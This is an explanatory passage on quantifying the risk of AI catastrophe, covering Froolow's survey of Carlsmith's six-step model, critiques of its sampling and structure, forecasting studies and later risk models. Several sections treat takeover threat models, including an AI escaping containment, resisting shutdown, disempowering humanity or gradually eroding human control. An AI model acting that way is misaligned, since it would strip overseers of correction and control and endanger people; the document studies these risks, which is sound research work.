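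The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift this estimate a lot. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event happened and if it did not.

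A question scored well if the forecasters expected its answer to change their estimates, so questions about shocking events that almost certainly won't happen scored badly. The team compared 13 of its questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would have answers by 2030, the team's were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, where the maximum is what a forecaster would learn from being told whether the extinction happens. The best popular question scored 0.28%.

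The superforecasters cared most about questions on concrete harm, while the experts also gave a lot of weight to whether anyone had aligned an AI. McCaslin and colleagues treated this difference cautiously, because the groups were tiny and the experts were all worried about AI while the superforecasters were mostly sceptical. Still, the difference suggests there may be no single best early sign of the kind Froolow looked for, since the best question depends on what the person asking already believes.

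Their measure is also narrower than the value of information in the house example, because it records how far an estimate would move but not what anyone would do differently. The owner who faces a rewiring bill of 60 would learn a lot from the builder but gain nothing, because the decision would stay the same.

The institute's researchers had also tested how much near-term evidence could settle. In the spring of 2023, they had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading and arguing together. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether outside evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI could operate on its own and resist attempts to shut it down, which is close to Froolow's containment step. But the participants' own forecasts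 implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This evidence suggests that Froolow picked a good question, but that funders who pay for the answer should expect most of the disagreement to remain.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists the institute's current work, including expert panels on AI progress and "conditional policy forecasts", in which forecasters estimate what would happen if a government or company adopted a particular policy. For example, they might estimate how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Such forecasts come closer to answering the objection about the urns, because forecasters directly estimate what an intervention would change.

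At least one funder has acted on work like this. According to the institute's chief executive, an earlier forecasting tournament predicted that AI systems would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests, and found that progress on those tests would not settle disagreements about AI's effects. Partly for that reason, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose better tests.

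## Whether the distribution is sound enough to act on

Separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds make sense only if both kinds of world are reasonably likely. If the risk were about 10% in every simulated world, there would be no need for a second plan or for research into which kind of world we live in. Froolow's funding advice therefore depends on roughly half the worlds having a risk below 3% and a small but real share having a risk above 35%. Critics doubted this distribution because Froolow had mixed different people's answers at random, because a few extreme answers had a lot of influence, and because catastrophe may not require all six steps.

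### Mixing optimists with pessimists

Synthetic sampling works only if knowing a person's answer to one question would not help you guess their answers to the others. Multiplying one forecaster's own answers, as Carlsmith did, does not require this assumption.

One commenter showed what can go wrong with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%, so Aida's overall risk is one in a million and Bjorn's is about 94%. If we trust them equally and keep each person's answers together, the simple mean is 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the average answer to each question is 54.5%, and the simple mean becomes

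0.545⁶ ≈ 2.6%

The shares of low-risk and high-risk worlds change even more:

| | Answers kept together | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a risk below 3% | 50% | 89% |
| Worlds between 3% and 35% | 0% | 9% |
| Worlds above 35% | 50% | 1.6% |

A funder who saw the first column would take both plans equally seriously, but a funder who saw the second would nearly ignore the high-risk plan.

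Which column is right depends on why Aida and Bjorn disagree. If they disagree about six unrelated facts, each may be right about some, and mixing their estimates is reasonable. But if Bjorn is gloomier on every question because of one underlying belief about AI, one of them is probably right about nearly everything. In that case, if we learned that Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should also trust him less on the rest. The commenter thought real disagreements were often like this.

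Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method. To defend the method, Froolow calculated the correlations between answers to the survey's questions. The answers were more correlated than chance would produce, but most of the correlation involved the question of whether alignment is hard, and Froolow judged that this much would not undermine the results. The commenter found this reassuring.

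Other figures from Froolow are less reassuring. Ten people gave all 19 of the answers below 10%: five gave one, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four. If these answers had been scattered at random among the 42 respondents, who answered six questions each, we would expect fewer than one person to have three or more, but three people did. Because the low answers are clustered, the artificial forecasts make low-risk worlds look too common. Only 24% of respondents gave any answer below 10%, while an artificial forecast, which can draw on six different people, has about a 38% chance of containing one.

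Another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the artificial forecasts. When Froolow did this, the simple mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow took this to mean that mixing might be lowering the result by about half, which did not seem fatal when everyone's estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten. Missing answers may also explain some of the gap. But 17.3% is slightly above Beckstead's 15%, so anyone who bets by the simple mean would no longer have a reason to lower the Future Fund's figure. A funder also can't tell from either average how many worlds are low-risk or high-risk when each respondent's answers are kept together.

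Jaime Sevilla, a proponent of the geometric mean of odds whom a commenter had quoted in the dispute over averages, thought the core problem was the assumption of independence and did not consider the choice of average a major fault. Sevilla would have calculated each forecaster's total risk and then averaged the totals using the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying each person's steps to get the totals gives the 2.3%, which is still below the Future Fund's 3% threshold. But the totals that respondents stated directly averaged 23.2%, apparently by the same method. Their answers about the steps therefore implied roughly a tenth of the risk they said they believed in. Sevilla also did not consider a survey like this strong evidence.

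### A few very low answers

The forecasting group Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest of its seven forecasts for each part of an estimate of nuclear risk. A commenter asked what would happen if Froolow did something similar. Samotsvety's forecasters are skilled and take care over each number, but some of Froolow's respondents may have given theirs little thought. Mixing respondents' answers also spreads the influence of an extreme respondent, because someone with three extreme answers can affect about three times as many artificial forecasts as real ones.

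Froolow dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, about four at each end. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, and worlds with extremely low risk became much rarer. After the trimming, only the answers about containment still differed by a factor of ten or more, so there was little variation left to produce low-risk worlds. Froolow had not thought of this test and conceded that it showed an important limitation.

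The claim that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world probably fails this test. In the full results, the median risk is about 3%, which is higher than the geometric mean of odds because extremely low results lower the mean. If the median is still higher than the geometric mean after trimming, most worlds have a risk above 7%. In two of Froolow's own checks, low-risk worlds made up only 35% to 40% of the total. One check used just the self-described experts, and the other used numbers from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers, adjusted to fit the Future Fund's question. That is still enough low-risk worlds to be worth planning for.

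Froolow was not sure that trimming was justified. In a cancer drug trial, the best estimate may be that a drug works 50% better than its rivals, even though the data can't rule out that it works worse. Froolow found it hard to believe that we know more about almost every step towards AI catastrophe than doctors know about a drug after a trial. This comparison is a good reason to expect a wide distribution, but it doesn't justify relying on four respondents per question to determine the width.

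A much larger survey avoids both the mixing and the multiplying because each respondent gave one overall figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers. Their mean was 16.2% and their median 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The answers follow the lopsided pattern Froolow described, with many low figures and a few very high ones, and no sampling method produced that pattern. Like Froolow's chart, the survey measures disagreement between people, but its size makes the general shape more believable than Froolow's 42 respondents could.

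### Steps that catastrophe may not need

The third challenge was to the Carlsmith model itself. The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's conjunctive model with a disjunctive one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe.

A commenter argued that a conjunctive model biases a survey towards low risk. Many people who are unsure will answer something near 50%, because anything else feels overconfident. Six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, which is also Froolow's headline figure. If the survey instead asked about six safeguards, all of which had to work for humanity to survive, the same answers would give a risk of 98.4%. The commenter thought this survey would be just as misleading. People may also fail to assume, as instructed, that all the earlier steps have happened. Mistakes like these could explain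 why the probabilities respondents gave for the steps multiplied to so much less than the total risk they stated.

Adding uncertainty moves the median risks in the two versions further apart. If each answer is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, instead of exactly 50%, the median falls from 1.6% to 0.4% in the conjunctive version and rises from 98.4% to 99.6% in the version with safeguards. The simple mean does not change in either. *A model based approach to ai existential risk* presents an interactive version of the Carlsmith model and uses this reversal as its main reply to Froolow, concluding that the apparent fall in risk is "only an illusion".

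The same article explains why the method worked for the Fermi paradox but not here. The Fermi question was how often the number of civilisations falls below one, whereas the overall probability of catastrophe is a mean. Froolow could correctly reply that asking how many worlds are low-risk is the same kind of question as Fermi's, but the reversal affects that question too. With answers of 20% or 80%, no world is high-risk in the conjunctive version and every world is high-risk in the other.

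So it matters a great deal whether Carlsmith's steps are truly necessary. Another commenter went through them and thought that several were not:

- **Strong incentives to build AGI.** People would build it anyway, out of curiosity or to win grants and academic posts, much as some scientists do reckless research on viruses.
- **Alignment being hard.** Even if it were easy, somebody would try a different approach because of a bad idea or just to see what happened.
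- **An AI doing great damage and then taking over.** This is a real requirement, but preventing it takes several successes of its own, such as a society that can withstand many destructive actors.
- **The takeover being an existential catastrophe.** This too is a real requirement, but a good outcome would need an AI with good values that also kept its successors aligned over a very long time.

Removing the first two steps would raise the product of the whole group's average answers from 18.7% to about 26%. Froolow replied that a model should multiply probabilities when an outcome requires several things to happen and add them when there are several routes to it. Because the commenter had kept about four steps, Froolow thought the distribution would still be skewed towards low-risk worlds.

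Froolow had also tested a shortened model with four steps, which treated deploying an AGI as the same event as the AGI gaining access to powerful resources, and disempowerment as the same event as catastrophe. Very low risks became less common, but the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. This doesn't answer the objection, because Froolow calculated each merged step by multiplying the respondent's answers to the two original steps. Someone who gave 5% for one and 90% for the other gets 4.5% for the merged step. The test shows the effect of keeping each respondent's pair of answers together, but it keeps all the original conditions for catastrophe.

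Froolow also identified a weakness in the model: it includes only one AGI. On average, the whole group put humanity's chance of containing an escaped AI at about 43%. If three such AIs appeared and the outcomes were independent, the chance of containing all three would be 0.43³, or about 8%. The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, since people would learn from the first case, but the example shows how much including several AIs could raise the estimated risk.

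Froolow replied that those who preferred disjunctive models should publish one. Commenters had pointed to essays by Soares and others, but these contained verbal arguments, with no linked probabilities that anyone could check. A critic can show that a step is unnecessary without a rival model, but needs one to say how much the answer should change. Another commenter suspected that such models were rare because the routes to catastrophe overlap and are hard to separate.

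### Publishing the structure

Froolow therefore recommended that forecasters publish the structure of their models, that readers review it as seriously as the numbers, and that funders pay experts in AI risk to do such work. Froolow had noticed that people on the forums often said that what they posted was only roughly their model, and implied that the real one was too complicated to explain. They had many ways to estimate the numbers, including surveys and prediction markets, but only Carlsmith's structure to put them in.

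In a follow-up essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, Froolow tried to show how much a single structural assumption can matter. Carlsmith modelled whether an AI gets through every step to catastrophe. Froolow compared this to asking whether a runner finishes a hurdles race, and thought the better question was who finishes first. An AI can no longer take over if researchers solve alignment or a nuclear war destroys civilisation first.

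Froolow simulated this race thousands of times, using dates from the survey. The median respondent expected catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in a model using only the medians, alignment would always be solved just too late. But respondents disagreed about the dates, and alignment came first in many of the simulated races. Froolow held the probabilities of the steps at their averages, so that only the new structure could change the result. The estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

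Humanity gains less safety than this suggests, since part of the difference went to other disasters, such as nuclear war. Froolow listed several limits of the simulation. It treats alignment as a problem that researchers solve all at once, removing the risk completely. It assumes that researchers are short of time, when they might be short of money or expertise, and it ignores how governments might respond. It may also double count the chance that researchers solve alignment first, because some respondents may already have lowered their probability of takeover for that reason before the race accounts for it again. Froolow did not claim to have built a better model than Carlsmith's in general, and expected experts to find other assumptions with larger effects. The assumption that there is a single AGI is a good candidate, and correcting it would raise the estimated risk.

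### Risk models since Froolow's essays

Froolow had expected the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project to settle much of this. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about AI catastrophe, and initial software that could assign probabilities to them. Froolow thought the project would be so much better than the survey that the survey would not be worth repeating. By 2023, Froolow believed that MTAIR had ended when FTX collapsed.

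The project later produced the interactive model in response to Froolow. Users can enter their own estimates, compare them with those of Carlsmith's reviewers, and give some weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. But *a model based approach to ai existential risk* still includes only one detailed structure, Carlsmith's, and treats people's uncertainty about each of the six steps as independent of their uncertainty about the others. Its makers proposed adding a model in which survival requires several successes and comparing the two. Participants at a later workshop also found that Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars of damage fitted badly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

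Other people have since published structures of their own. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities. In one scenario, which reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's high estimate, they are 95%, 80%, 80% and 80%, and the total is 73%. Multiplying all four would give only 49%. The total fits a structure in which the first two things must happen and then either of the last two is enough:

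0.95 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 73%

This is the kind of model Froolow asked for, with multiplication in one part and alternative routes in another. But its scenarios give estimates from below 0.01% to about 70%. Their inputs illustrate the opinions of well-known people, and the paper explicitly makes no prediction about which scenario is right.

Philosophers have also worked on structure. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, comments on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that resembles a "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which disaster happens only if every layer of protection fails. Grossi argues that someone with no opinion about the layers should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) maps many ways things could go wrong, including a gradual loss of human control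 over institutions without any sudden catastrophe, which Carlsmith's chain would miss. It gives no overall probability, on the ground that this would require an explicit probabilistic model and supporting evidence.

The most thorough recent review, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that Froolow's complaints are still fair. It drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. Researchers do not agree on which model structure suits which risk. Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified, since an AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Correcting the assumption is laborious because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly, from ten in a model with five inputs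 to 45 in a model with ten.

The quantitative work they describe is mainly about criminals or states using AI for cyberattacks. Some of it has published steps and a distribution for each input, as Froolow wanted, but it doesn't cover loss of control. For that danger, modellers have no past cases to learn from and no agreed list of steps like the one cybersecurity experts use. The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. Looking for common results across these models is more practical than trying to find the single correct structure. If the same safeguard helps most in models with different structures, a funder can act on that even when the models' totals are far apart.

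Some modellers have begun to use AI systems as simulated experts because human experts are scarce and expensive. This could make the distribution less sound for Froolow's purposes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* found that the middle 90% of AI models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and that human researchers' answers varied five times as much. A distribution built from the AI models' answers would contain almost no high-risk worlds, even if human experts remained divided.
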